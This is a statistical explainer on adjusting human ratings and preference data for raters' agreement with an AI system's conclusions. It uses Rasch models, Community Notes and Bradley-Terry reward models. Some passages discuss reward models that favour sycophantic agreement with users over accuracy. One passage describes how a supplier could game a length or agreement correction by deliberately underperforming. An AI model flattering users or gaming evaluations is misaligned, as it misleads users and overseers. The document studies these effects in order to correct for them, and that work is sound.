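| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.50 | −0.32 |

Memo A's lead disappears if the reliability of the city's question is about 0.55. If the city believes the reliability is higher, it can still say that memo A is ahead, though this doesn't yet allow for chance.

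It would be better to ask raters for their belief more than once. The correlation between their answers on two different days gives an estimate of reliability. A structural equation model, which treats the true belief as an unobserved variable behind both answers, can use that estimate to correct *b*. Even simply averaging the answers helps. If each answer has a reliability of 0.7, the average has a reliability of about 0.82, and the analyst would report a gap of 0.32 instead of 0.40, closer to the true gap of 0.19.

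The table applies to agreement scores based on probabilities or other graded answers. Errors in a yes-or-no answer cannot be classical, because a firm supporter who ticks the wrong box can only move from +1 to −1. If one in ten raters on each side ticked the wrong box, a recorded split of 70 to 30 would mean a true split of 75 to 25. The true *b* would be 0.84 and the true gap only 0.04, so the analyst would have underestimated both the effect of agreement and the panel's lean.

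### Answers that drift towards 50%

When Danz and colleagues explained their payment formula, participants' reported beliefs shifted towards 50%, and this error does not average out. In *Online Appendices to Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) model what happens when a researcher uses such reports as a control variable. The researcher sees a participant's true belief with probability 1 − *α* and only the central value with probability *α*. As a result, the estimated effect of belief shrinks towards zero, and the researcher wrongly attributes part of that effect to differences between the groups being compared.

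In the city's case, those groups are the two memos. If the true gap is 0.40, the true *b* is 0.6, and 22.3% of raters on both sides report 50% despite being firm, the appendix formula gives an adjusted gap of 0.52. The 22.3% figure matches the centre bias that Danz and colleagues estimated among participants who knew the exact payment formula. Among participants who knew only that accurate reports were best, the estimate was 3.4%, which could not be distinguished from zero.

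The bias arises because some raters hide their views by shading their stated beliefs towards 50% and others don't. If every rater moved 22.3% of the way towards 50%, all the agreement scores would shrink in proportion, the estimate of *b* would rise to 0.77 to compensate, and the adjusted figures would not change.

Danz and colleagues simulated the effect with data from a tournament experiment. The question was whether women were less likely than men to enter the tournament, after allowing for how confident they were of winning. In the group that had not received details of the payment, the gap was about 12 percentage points in resampled data and was not statistically significant. Replacing half of the beliefs with the central value raised the gap to 19 points. The gap was 38 points in the group that had received the details, so the model explained only part of the difference between the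 groups. With about 70 people in each group, chance could also have contributed.

They then tried to recover the true relationship from the biased reports by replacing the answers closest to the centre with predictions from the other answers. This only moved the result from 38 points to between 35 and 36. The analyst doesn't know which answers of 50% are sincere, or what the insincere ones should have been. The city therefore has to prevent this error when it asks the question.

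### Adjusting for the prior or measuring change

The city could ask raters for their beliefs before and after they read a memo, instead of asking for ratings. The analyst could then subtract each rater's first answer from the second, or use the first answer as a covariate in a regression that predicts the second. These two methods can give opposite results. This is called Lord's paradox, after the statistician Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967.

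*Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) retells Lord's example. A university weighs its students in September and in June. On average, neither the boys nor the girls have gained weight, so a statistician who compares changes finds no difference between them. Another statistician compares boys and girls who weighed the same in September, and finds that the boys are heavier in June.

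The city could face the same puzzle. Suppose supporters give the charge an average 80% chance of cutting traffic, both before and after reading memo A, and opponents give it 20% both times. Measured by average change, the memo has affected neither side. But suppose also that raters whose first answer differed from their side's average move 40% of the way back to it. If a supporter and an opponent both start at 50%, the supporter finishes at 62% and the opponent at 38%. Supporters finish 24 points higher than opponents who gave the same first answer.

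A change score subtracts the whole first answer, while the regression estimates how much of it carries over to the second, here 60%. Some of the return to the average may be random error in the first answer that did not recur in the second. The supporter who answered 50% may have believed something closer to 80% all along, in which case random error accounts for some or even all of the 24-point difference, but the difference is real if people's beliefs changed.

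Tennant and colleagues conclude that change scores and adjustment for the starting value tend to be wrong in opposite directions. In their simulation, being male directly added 6.0 kg to a student's June weight at any given September weight. Change scores gave 0.0 kg, while adjusting for September weight gave the correct 6.0 kg if the scales were perfect, 7.8 kg with one imprecise measurement and 7.0 kg with the average of two. They also simulated physical activity that depended on sex and affected both weights. If the analyst ignored it, adjustment gave only 2.4 kg even with perfect scales. The matter is not entirely settled, because other statisticians whom they quote prefer change scores for comparing existing groups.

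Random assignment avoids the paradox. If the city gives each rater one memo at random, the two groups have similar priors on average, and both methods estimate the same difference in how far the memos shift raters' views. Adjustment is usually more precise, but either method would still measure the memos' persuasiveness rather than their quality.

An analyst who subtracted the agreement score directly from each rating would repeat the change-score mistake, fixing *b* at 1 without estimating it. Memo A's lead would fall to 0.08 points instead of 0.40, and the size of the correction would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

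### One-sided panels, style and topic

With 97 supporters and three opponents, the analyst can still calculate *b*, but only imprecisely. Under the same assumptions about individual scores, the margin of error on the adjusted gap grows from about 0.45 points to 1.2. If one of the three opponents rated memo A three points higher, the adjusted gap would rise by half a point. Those three people may also be unusual in other ways, since almost nobody else in their profession shares their opinion.

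Graded priors do not solve this. If every rater gives the charge a 70% to 95% chance of being right, agreement scores run from +0.4 to +0.9 for memo A and from −0.9 to −0.4 for memo B. No score is near zero, so comparing the memos there would depend entirely on assuming that ratings change linearly with agreement. Tennant and colleagues advise limiting comparisons to values that occur in both groups, and here there are none. The city would have to recruit some opponents or admit that it can't separate quality from agreement.

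Style can be confused with agreement when the two sides have different tastes. A clear style that everyone likes raises a memo's quality term and doesn't change *b*. But suppose memo A is full of tables and memo B of case histories, and most supporters are planners who like tables while most opponents prefer case histories. The city's ratings could then look exactly as they do even if nobody cared whether a memo agreed with them. Tennant and colleagues point out that in Lord's example, boys and girls probably ate in separate halls with different diets, so nobody could separate the effects of sex, hall and diet.

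The city could commission four memos, one for and one against the charge in each style, and have both sides score all of them. If supporters prefer tables regardless of the conclusion, the analyst can estimate that preference separately and remove it from *b*. An AI system can rewrite a memo cheaply, but someone has to check that the rewrite hasn't changed the evidence.

Differences between topics are easier to handle if the model has a term for every memo. Without those terms, the analyst would compare all ratings with an agreement score of +1 to all those with a score of −1. In the city's data, these average 5.68 and 4.32, which gives a *b* of 0.68 instead of 0.6. The estimate is too high because most raters happen to agree with the better memo, so some of its quality looks like an effect of agreement. In an evaluation that covers traffic, housing and schools, the error could be much larger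 if the AI system gives its best advice on the topics where most raters already share its conclusions.

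## What do Rasch and item-response models add?

The regression assumes equal steps on the rating scale, but raters may not treat the steps as equal. Some give a 4 to any competent memo but save 7 for the best they have ever read. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, don't need equal steps. They infer a latent trait, such as a student's ability or a memo's quality, from graded or yes-or-no responses. When people do the scoring, analysts often use a version called the many-facet Rasch model.

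### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a rater is to give a particular score instead of the score just below it:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

Here *P*ₖ is the probability of a score of *k*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, in units called logits. Criterion difficulty matters if the city asks for several scores, such as one for evidence and one for clarity, and high scores are harder to earn on one of them. The threshold is the difficulty of getting from a score of *k* − 1 to *k*.

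Suppose a memo has a quality of 1.8, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, the rater has a severity of 0.5, and the threshold between 4 and 5 is also 0.5. The log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the rater is about 1.8 times as likely to give the memo a 5 as a 4. For a stricter rater, with a severity of 1.1, the log-odds are zero and the two scores are equally likely.

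The analyst estimates every threshold from the ratings, so the steps can differ in size. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also give each rater separate thresholds. This lets them distinguish a strict rater from one who avoids both ends of the scale, which a simple average can't do.

Thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. Each should be higher than the one before, because a 6 should be harder to earn than a 5. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models rated how hateful social media comments were, using ten items. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no general order. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, so a high agreement statistic would not have revealed the fault. If the city found disordered thresholds, it could merge neighbouring scores.

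As in the regression, raters have to overlap before the analyst can separate severity from quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per output as an example of useful repetition, but they warn that it cannot replace overlap. The city's raters all score both memos, so their severity cancels here too, and this model would rank the memos in the same order as the raw averages.

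### A ranking that changed

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to data that OpenAI collected for research published in 2020. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", or methods of summarizing. Most were language models, and the others included human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. The data contain 6,312 ratings and cover 639 articles, although the paper also gives 639 as the number of summaries.

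Pairs of raters agreed only moderately, reaching 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Many summaries had a single rater, so a method's average score depended partly on who rated its summaries.

In the raw averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, followed by one trained on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. One of them had received scores from a severe rater who tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

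The new ranking is less well supported than the method. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model for all 19 methods, so they fitted a separate model to each. Each model has its own zero point, so comparing quality across methods requires a further assumption, such as that each method's raters were equally severe on average. But they made the adjustment because raters can differ in severity. They call their results a proof of concept. The summarisers are also many generations old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current AI systems.

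### Adding agreement to the model

Because the city's supporters and opponents are equally severe on average, a severity correction leaves memo A's raw lead of 0.88 points intact. The analyst needs to add the agreement component:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = output quality − criterion difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ + *b* × agreement score

*b* is now in logits instead of points, which matters near the ends of the scale. Suppose the thresholds are one logit apart, from −2.5 to 2.5, and *b* is 0.6. A memo that gets 4.0 from a neutral rater would get about 4.6 from firm supporters of its conclusion and 3.4 from firm opponents, a difference of 1.2 points. A memo that gets 6.5 from a neutral rater would get about 6.7 from supporters and 6.15 from opponents, a difference of just over half a point, because supporters have almost no room to go higher.

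The regression would give *b* as 0.6 points for the middling memo and 0.27 for the excellent one. An analyst might then conclude that good advice overcomes prejudice, when the effect looks smaller only because scores can't go above 7. The item-response model can fit both memos with one value of *b*. This limit matters in practice because most of the raters in the summary data gave many scores of 7. For memos that score between 4 and 6, as the city's do, the two methods would probably give similar results.

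An analyst without recorded priors could add a separate term for each pairing of rater and memo, called a rater-by-output interaction. With only one score per pairing, the analyst couldn't distinguish these terms from random error, but could estimate them if raters scored each memo on several criteria. The terms might show that Anna rates memo A higher than her severity and the memo's quality predict, but they would not show why.

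They would also leave memo A's lead in place. Analysts normally require interaction terms to average zero across the panel, because otherwise they could add a point to a memo's quality and subtract it from all the memo's interactions without changing any prediction. The memo's quality is then still the panel's average view of it, and 70% of the panel support the charge. The agreement score avoids this problem because its zero always means that a rater is undecided.

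Explanatory item-response models replace such unexplained terms with measured causes. One application is similar in structure to the city's problem. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier work that used an item-response model and found that human annotators label a hateful comment differently when it targets a group they identify with. That match between rater and text plays the same role as the agreement score, although it concerns identity instead of belief.

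### When *b* differs between raters

Some raters may be better than others at judging a memo they disagree with. The analyst can let *b* vary:

*b* for a rater = average *b* + effect of the rater's covariates + the rater's own deviation

The covariates could include the rater's profession or score on questions about traffic. Ignoring such differences can bias the adjusted figures. Suppose *b* is 0.4 points among the 40 transport planners, of whom 32 support the charge, and 0.8 among the other 60 raters, of whom 38 support it. The panel's make-up then adds 0.45 points to memo A's lead. An analyst who fits a single *b* would estimate it at 0.655 and subtract 0.52 points, slightly too much.

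Estimating *b* for one individual takes far more data. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as assumed earlier, the estimate of a firm rater's *b* would have a standard error of about 1.06 after two memos, even if the analyst knew the memos' quality. Reducing this to 0.25 would take about 36 memos, half on each side. Analysts therefore usually assume that raters' values of *b* are spread around an average, and estimate the average and the spread. This pulls the most uncertain individual estimates towards the average.

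Standard software can fit such models. *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet Rasch model is a special case of multilevel regression, and that a judge's severity can depend on characteristics of the person being judged. In the city's case, a rater's severity would depend on the memo's conclusion.

Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, used this approach to analyse the scores given to 187 science teachers' comments on three classroom videos. The raters were three trained people, an older machine-learning system and GPT-4. The variance in their severity was 0.25 for comments about the students' thinking and 6.34 for comments about how the teacher in the video had responded, which required more interpretation to score. The variance from raters being stricter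 about some videos than others also rose, but only from 0.008 to 0.129. These figures are rough, because there were only five raters and the two machines were at opposite extremes of severity. Still, a severity correction works well for data like these, where raters differ mainly in how strict they are overall. The city's raters, by contrast, are equally strict overall but inconsistent between memos.

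*The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) describes a model that adds a stage between quality and ratings. Each output has an ideal score on each criterion, and each rater's scores vary around it according to that rater's bias and inconsistency. *Covariates of the Rating Process in Hierarchical Models for Multiple Ratings* (Mariano and Junker, 2007) extends the model to include covariates such as features of an essay grader's training. The city's analyst could enter the agreement score as one of these covariates. If the ideal score were 5 and *b* were 0.6 points, firm supporters' scores would centre on 5.6 and firm opponents' on 4.4.

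The extra stage also produces more cautious estimates of precision. An ordinary Rasch model treats 100 scores for one memo as 100 separate pieces of evidence about the memo's quality, so the uncertainty keeps shrinking as the city adds raters. In the hierarchical model, adding raters only makes the estimate of the ideal score more precise. That score is still an uncertain measure of the memo's underlying quality, and the city would have to add criteria to learn more about that quality.

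### Is misfit a warning or something to model?

Sachdeva and Boudol tested interactions of this kind. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the items' difficulty at values estimated from thousands of human annotators, then added a term for each pairing of a language model with an item. They used a Wald test, which divides each term by its standard error, to check whether the term differed reliably from zero, and 30 of the 90 terms did. They then paired the models with the groups that the comments targeted, and 82 of 126 terms were significant. For example, every model was more likely to call a comment hateful if it targeted Muslims. Chance alone would produce roughly five to nine significant results in the first set and six to 13 in the second, depending on whether the cut-off was 5% or 10%.

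The city could run the same test by pairing each side of the panel with each memo's conclusion. In the regression, *b* is 0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.12. The Wald statistic is therefore about 5, far above the usual cut-off of 1.96, so the ratings clearly depend on whether raters agree with the memo's conclusion.

Many statisticians would keep the agreement term in the model and report the adjusted figures. The Rasch tradition that Sachdeva and Boudol follow instead requires a measuring instrument to work the same way whoever uses it, and requires the data to fit the model. It treats poor fit as information about the criteria, the raters or the thing being measured, which the analyst should not remove by adjusting the model. Linacre applied a similar standard in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* when he called for a "truly measurement-based" version of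 the model by Patz and colleagues.

A strict Rasch analyst would conclude that the city's scale does not measure the same thing for supporters and opponents. The city might replace a general question about merit with narrower ones, such as whether the memo's figures support its traffic forecast, and then test again. If both sides answer a question alike, the city doesn't have to assume what a neutral rater would say. But Deans-Browne and colleagues asked specifically about the quality of arguments and still found a large effect of belief. The city should probably improve its questions first and then model whatever effect remains.

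Discarding the raters who fit badly would be a serious mistake. In a model without an agreement term, the memos' estimated quality is closer to supporters' ratings because supporters are the majority. Their average scores are 0.36 points from the panel's averages of 5.44 and 4.56, while opponents' are 0.84 points away. A rule that removed the worst-fitting raters would therefore mostly remove opponents. Removing all the opponents would increase memo A's lead from 0.88 to 1.6 points, and the remaining ratings would fit the model very well.

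An analyst also can't tell from misfit alone what caused it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 summaries, then measured how far the ratings of each summary departed from the model's predictions. The quality estimates from people and from AI judges had a rank correlation of 0.37. For the departures on each criterion, the correlation was only 0.09, so summaries with large departures in the human ratings were little more likely than others to have them in the AI ratings. Cong and colleagues note that a large departure may reflect disagreement between raters, a badly fitting model or some structure that the model omits. In the city's case, a memo that divides supporters from opponents could look much like a memo that is hard to judge, and the analyst needs the recorded priors to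 tell them apart.

### Inferring viewpoints from the ratings

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, adjusts for raters' views without asking about them. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version. They recognised that ratings depend on raters' prior beliefs but had no record of those beliefs, so they inferred them from the pattern of ratings:

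predicted rating = overall average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The last term resembles *b* × agreement score. It is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system uses matrix factorisation to find the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It assigns similar viewpoints to raters who tend to like the same notes.

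The method also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for leniency and helpfulness as for viewpoints. The model therefore uses viewpoints to explain as much of the pattern as possible before it raises a note's helpfulness term. Wojcik and colleagues labelled a note helpful if this term reached 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and cut-off in a replication, and describes the helpfulness term as the note's latent quality.

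Survey experiments gave the method some support. Wojcik and colleagues compared the notes it selected with notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Democrats found the method's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten. People who saw them were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the notes chosen by vote. But the researchers, who worked at Twitter, had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate how well the chosen one performs. In a later survey of notes that the method selected, the reduction was 26%.

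The method doesn't ask raters for their beliefs, so being asked can't affect their ratings, and an analyst can apply the method to old ratings. But it needs many ratings from each person, and Wojcik and colleagues required at least ten. If each of the city's raters scored only two memos, a model with a leniency and a viewpoint for each rater could reproduce almost any scores.

A more basic problem is that an analyst can't tell from the ratings which viewpoint is neutral. Gamba, Ha and colleagues prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) that the analyst can move the zero point of the viewpoint scale, change the quality estimates to compensate, and leave every predicted rating the same. For example, if supporters have a viewpoint of +1, opponents −1, memo A +0.6 and memo B −0.6, all three rows of this table reproduce the city's four group averages exactly.

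| Viewpoint treated as neutral | Quality of memo A | Quality of memo B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, halfway to the opponents | 4.90 | 5.10 |
| 0, midway between the sides | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| +0.4, the panel's average | 5.44 | 4.56 |

Gamba and colleagues show that no method can choose between such rows from the ratings alone. The penalties in Community Notes select one. Under simplifying assumptions, including that a note's quality is unrelated to its political leaning, they place neutral somewhere between the true midpoint and the average rater. In simulations with equal penalties and a moderately leaning panel, neutral fell about halfway between the two. For the city, halfway would mean a viewpoint of +0.2 and a lead of 0.64 points for memo A, compared with 0.40 in the regression. The heavier penalty on helpfulness in Community Notes should move neutral closer to the true midpoint, but not all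 the way.

Recording priors supplies the missing information, because an undecided rater scores zero whatever the rest of the panel believes. Treating undecided as neutral is still a choice, but the city makes it openly. Gamba and colleagues suggest other outside information that would help, including expert-labelled examples and direct signs of quality, such as whether a note cites its sources.

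The inferred viewpoint may also be the wrong belief to adjust for. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and allowed raters to differ in two ways instead of one. The main division was between left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and found that including it improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model. Wojcik and colleagues had tried a second dimension on their much smaller data set and found that it added little.

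Omitting the second dimension seems to matter for some notes. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-dimensional model scored the most divisive notes as less helpful and did not record that one group of raters had supported them. Andreou and Sirivianos caution that some of these notes may really have been worse, since the two-dimensional model also gave them low helpfulness scores.

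If the city inferred viewpoints from ratings on many subjects, it would probably recover each rater's general politics, which might be a poor guide to their view of the charge. Clara, who expects the charge to cut traffic but opposes it for the sake of low-paid drivers, may agree with Anna on nearly every other issue. The model would then assign them similar viewpoints and could attribute Clara's low rating of memo A to a flaw in the memo.

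A developer with thousands of rated memos could combine the two methods by recording priors from a few hundred raters and comparing them with the inferred viewpoints. If the two matched closely, the recorded priors could set the zero point, and the inferred viewpoints could be used in place of priors for the other raters. If they didn't, the developer would know that its raters were divided mainly over something other than the question in the memos.

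## How can preference data be corrected before a reward model learns from them?

So far the city's raters have scored each memo. In preference data, they only choose between two responses. A reward model trained on biased choices can pass that bias on to the AI's advice.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward *r*, and the difference between two rewards determines how often raters choose one response over the other:

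P(rater chooses response 1) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Turned round, the formula says that the difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

*r*₁ − *r*₂ = log[P/(1 − P)]

The developer trains the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(*r* of chosen response − *r* of rejected response), the loss given in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). This formula has no term for why a rater made a choice.

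Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons between response 1, which favours the congestion charge, and response 2, which opposes it. Supporters of the charge make 700 of the comparisons and choose response 1 70% of the time. Opponents make the other 300 and choose it 40% of the time. Response 1 is therefore chosen in 490 + 120 = 610 comparisons, or 61%, and the reward model learns to score it log(0.61/0.39) = 0.45 higher than response 2. If each side had made half the comparisons, response 1 would have been chosen 55% of the time and the difference in score would have been 0.20, so more than half of the learned difference comes from supporters making more of the comparisons.

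Further training can magnify this. Developers usually maximise reward while penalising the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the response's reward and *β* is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the system initially gives the two responses equally often, and *β* is 5. A reward lead of 0.20 would raise response 1's share to 73%, but a lead of 0.45 would raise it to 90%. The difference between the two cases would be 17 percentage points in the system's behaviour, compared with six in the raters' choices.

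Reward models can also exaggerate a bias in preference data, such as a preference for longer responses. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference data sets, and that reward models trained on such data gave rewards that were strongly linked to length.

### Agreement with the user and with the rater

In the example, raters favoured the response that matched their own view. Shapira and colleagues' analysis of sycophancy instead covers responses that match the user's view. A balanced panel of raters does not remove that kind of agreement.

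Suppose residents write to a chatbot, each stating a view on the charge, and it drafts two equally good replies, one for the charge and one against. Suppose also that matching the rater's view adds 0.6 to the log-odds that the rater chooses a reply, and matching the user's view adds 0.4. Raters would then choose the reply in favour of the charge this often:

| | User supports the charge | User opposes the charge |
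|---|---|---|
| Rater supports the charge | 73% | 55% |
| Rater opposes the charge | 45% | 27% |

A panel with equal numbers on each side would choose the reply favourable to the charge 59% of the time for users who support it and 41% of the time for users who oppose it. Neither side of the debate gains overall, but the reward model still learns to favour replies that agree with the user.

Often the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the replies, so the rater's view is the same as the user's. Only the 73% and 27% cells then remain. The tilt towards the user is larger, and the analyst can't tell how much of it comes from raters' own beliefs.

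Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent labelling does, but they have not tested it. The table does not test it either, because it assumes that raters favour their own view.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how agreeable the responses in three preference data sets were. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

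| Data set | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open platform | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The large gap for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since people there judge replies to their own messages. But the data sets also differ in their prompts, AI systems and instructions to raters, any of which could explain the gap. A proper test would randomly assign each pair of replies to either the person who wrote the prompt or someone else.

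The study also gives some reason not to treat all agreement as a fault. Ties were the most common result in all three data sets, and preferred responses were often more agreeable when the user's claim was valid. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favor agreement in general, even though raters were rewarding responses for being right.

Recording priors does not by itself solve the problem of raters writing their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated raters who cared either about helpfulness or about harmlessness, and varied how often each rater's prompts matched that concern. They gave the reward models each rater's concern as an input. When prompts and concerns always matched in the training data, all three models were right slightly less than 55% of the time on mismatched prompts, hardly better than guessing.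 Accuracy rose as they added mismatched examples to the training data.

The developer should have opponents rate some of the supporters' prompts, and supporters rate some of the opponents'. If raters only see prompts from users who share their view, the developer can't separate the effect of the rater's belief from the effect of the user's, even if it knows what every rater believes.

### When optimization increases agreement

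Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response endorses the user's stance and the other corrects it. Their statistic is the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsing response:

*B* = average of log[P(endorsing response wins) / P(correcting response wins)]

The average covers the pairs the system would produce before this training. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices correctly and there is enough data, *B* equals the average reward of endorsing responses minus the average reward of correcting ones. Gentle optimization then makes the system agree more when *B* is positive and less when it is negative.

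In the residents' example, with a balanced panel, *B* is about 0.37 both for users who support the charge and for users who oppose it. Neither stance is known to be false, so "correcting" here only means disagreeing. If residents chose between replies to their own messages, *B* would be 1.0.

*B* can be negative even when raters usually choose the endorsing response. Suppose nine-tenths of endorsing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other tenth win only 1% of the time. Endorsing responses win 54% of the time overall, yet *B* is about −0.09, because responses that almost always lose have very low log-odds.

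The result of strong optimization depends more on the best responses than on the average ones. Suppose a system endorses the user's view half the time and corrects it the other half. Every endorsement has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is excellent, has a reward of 3. The developer has the system draft several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*. With two drafts, the chosen response endorses the user's view 70% of the time. With 20, it does so only 36% of the time, because at least one draft is usually an excellent correction. A trial with few drafts could mislead the developer about the effect of stronger optimization.

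The system's behaviour before training also matters. If it almost never endorses a false belief, training has little such agreement to amplify, whatever the rewards.

To find out how often reward models favor agreeing with the user over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing tests and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

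They then applied best-of-*N* to another AI system. As the theory predicts, increasing the number of drafts raised agreement on the prompts with a positive tilt and lowered it on the others. On most prompts, optimizing against the reward models pushed towards the correction rather than agreement.

The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user probably produces more encouraging and less hedged prose, which a reward model may score higher for its style alone, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also fairly small and publicly available, while leading developers often use much larger private ones. Most of the questions had known answers. The result shows that reward models trained on human choices can favour agreement, but not how often they do so for policy advice.

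### Adding agreement as a covariate

If the developer knows each rater's prior, it can enter agreement in the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing response 1 = *r*₁ − *r*₂ + *b* × (agreement score for response 1 − agreement score for response 2)

For a firm supporter, the difference in agreement scores is 1 − (−1) = +2, and for a firm opponent it is −2. Response 1 won 70% of the time among supporters, a log-odds of 0.85, and 40% of the time among opponents, a log-odds of −0.41. The difference in rewards is the midpoint of these log-odds, 0.22, and *b* is 0.31. Setting the difference in agreement to zero gives a predicted win rate of σ(0.22), or about 55.5%.

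This method has a precedent in AlpacaEval, an automated test in which an AI judge compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline system. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise a system's score by making it wordier. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the system, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero to predict what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long.

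The correction removed most of the advantage of wordy answers. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed, but after the correction its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that improvement (*p* = 0.07).

Length is easier to correct for than agreement. A program can count words, and the count is the same for every judge, whereas the agreement score depends on what each rater has reported. Dubois and colleagues could also check their result against human judgments from Chatbot Arena, but the city has no independent ranking of policy memos to use in the same way.

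In a large data set, only one or two raters may see each pair of responses. In that case, the developer can include the agreement term in the reward model's training loss, so the model learns the rewards and *b* together, and leave the term out when scoring new responses. Comparisons about parking or housing would help estimate the same *b*, as long as agreement matters about equally on each subject. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their correction in training with human feedback, but they tested it only on AlpacaEval.

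The prediction at zero can be wrong if the data lack variety. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction needs both long and short answers from every system, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. A developer comparing AI systems would likewise need choices about each system's advice from both supporters and opponents.

The quality of a response may also be correlated with its conclusion. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of 0.6. The models predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new answers of the same kind, but only 59.7% when the correlation was negative. Similarly, if an AI system's best memos favour the charge, a reward model may reward support for the charge as if it were quality, even after the covariate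 has removed the effect of raters' beliefs. To separate the two, the developer would need training data that includes some good memos against the charge and some bad ones for it.

A supplier could also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of a system's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The ordinary win rate of the resulting set was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the failures to length and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Limiting the length term reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. If the correction were for agreement instead of length, a supplier might deliberately write weak memos whenever it expected raters to disagree, hoping the analyst would attribute the low win rate to disagreement. Using one *b* for all suppliers should make this harder.

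### Reweighting the comparisons

The developer can instead leave the model alone and change how much each comparison counts. To give the two sides equal influence, it multiplies each supporter's comparison by 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and each opponent's by 0.5/0.3 = 1.667 in the training loss. Each side then has a total weight of 500, and response 1's win rate is

(500 × 0.70 + 500 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 55%

Unequal weights make the result less precise, because it depends more on the 300 opponents. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

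(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 1,190 ≈ 840

The reweighted comparisons are about as informative as 840 equally weighted ones, which is a small loss of information for removing six points of bias. The loss grows rapidly as panels become more one-sided. With 970 comparisons from supporters and 30 from opponents, the effective sample would be only about 116, and each opponent's choice would count 32 times as much as a supporter's.

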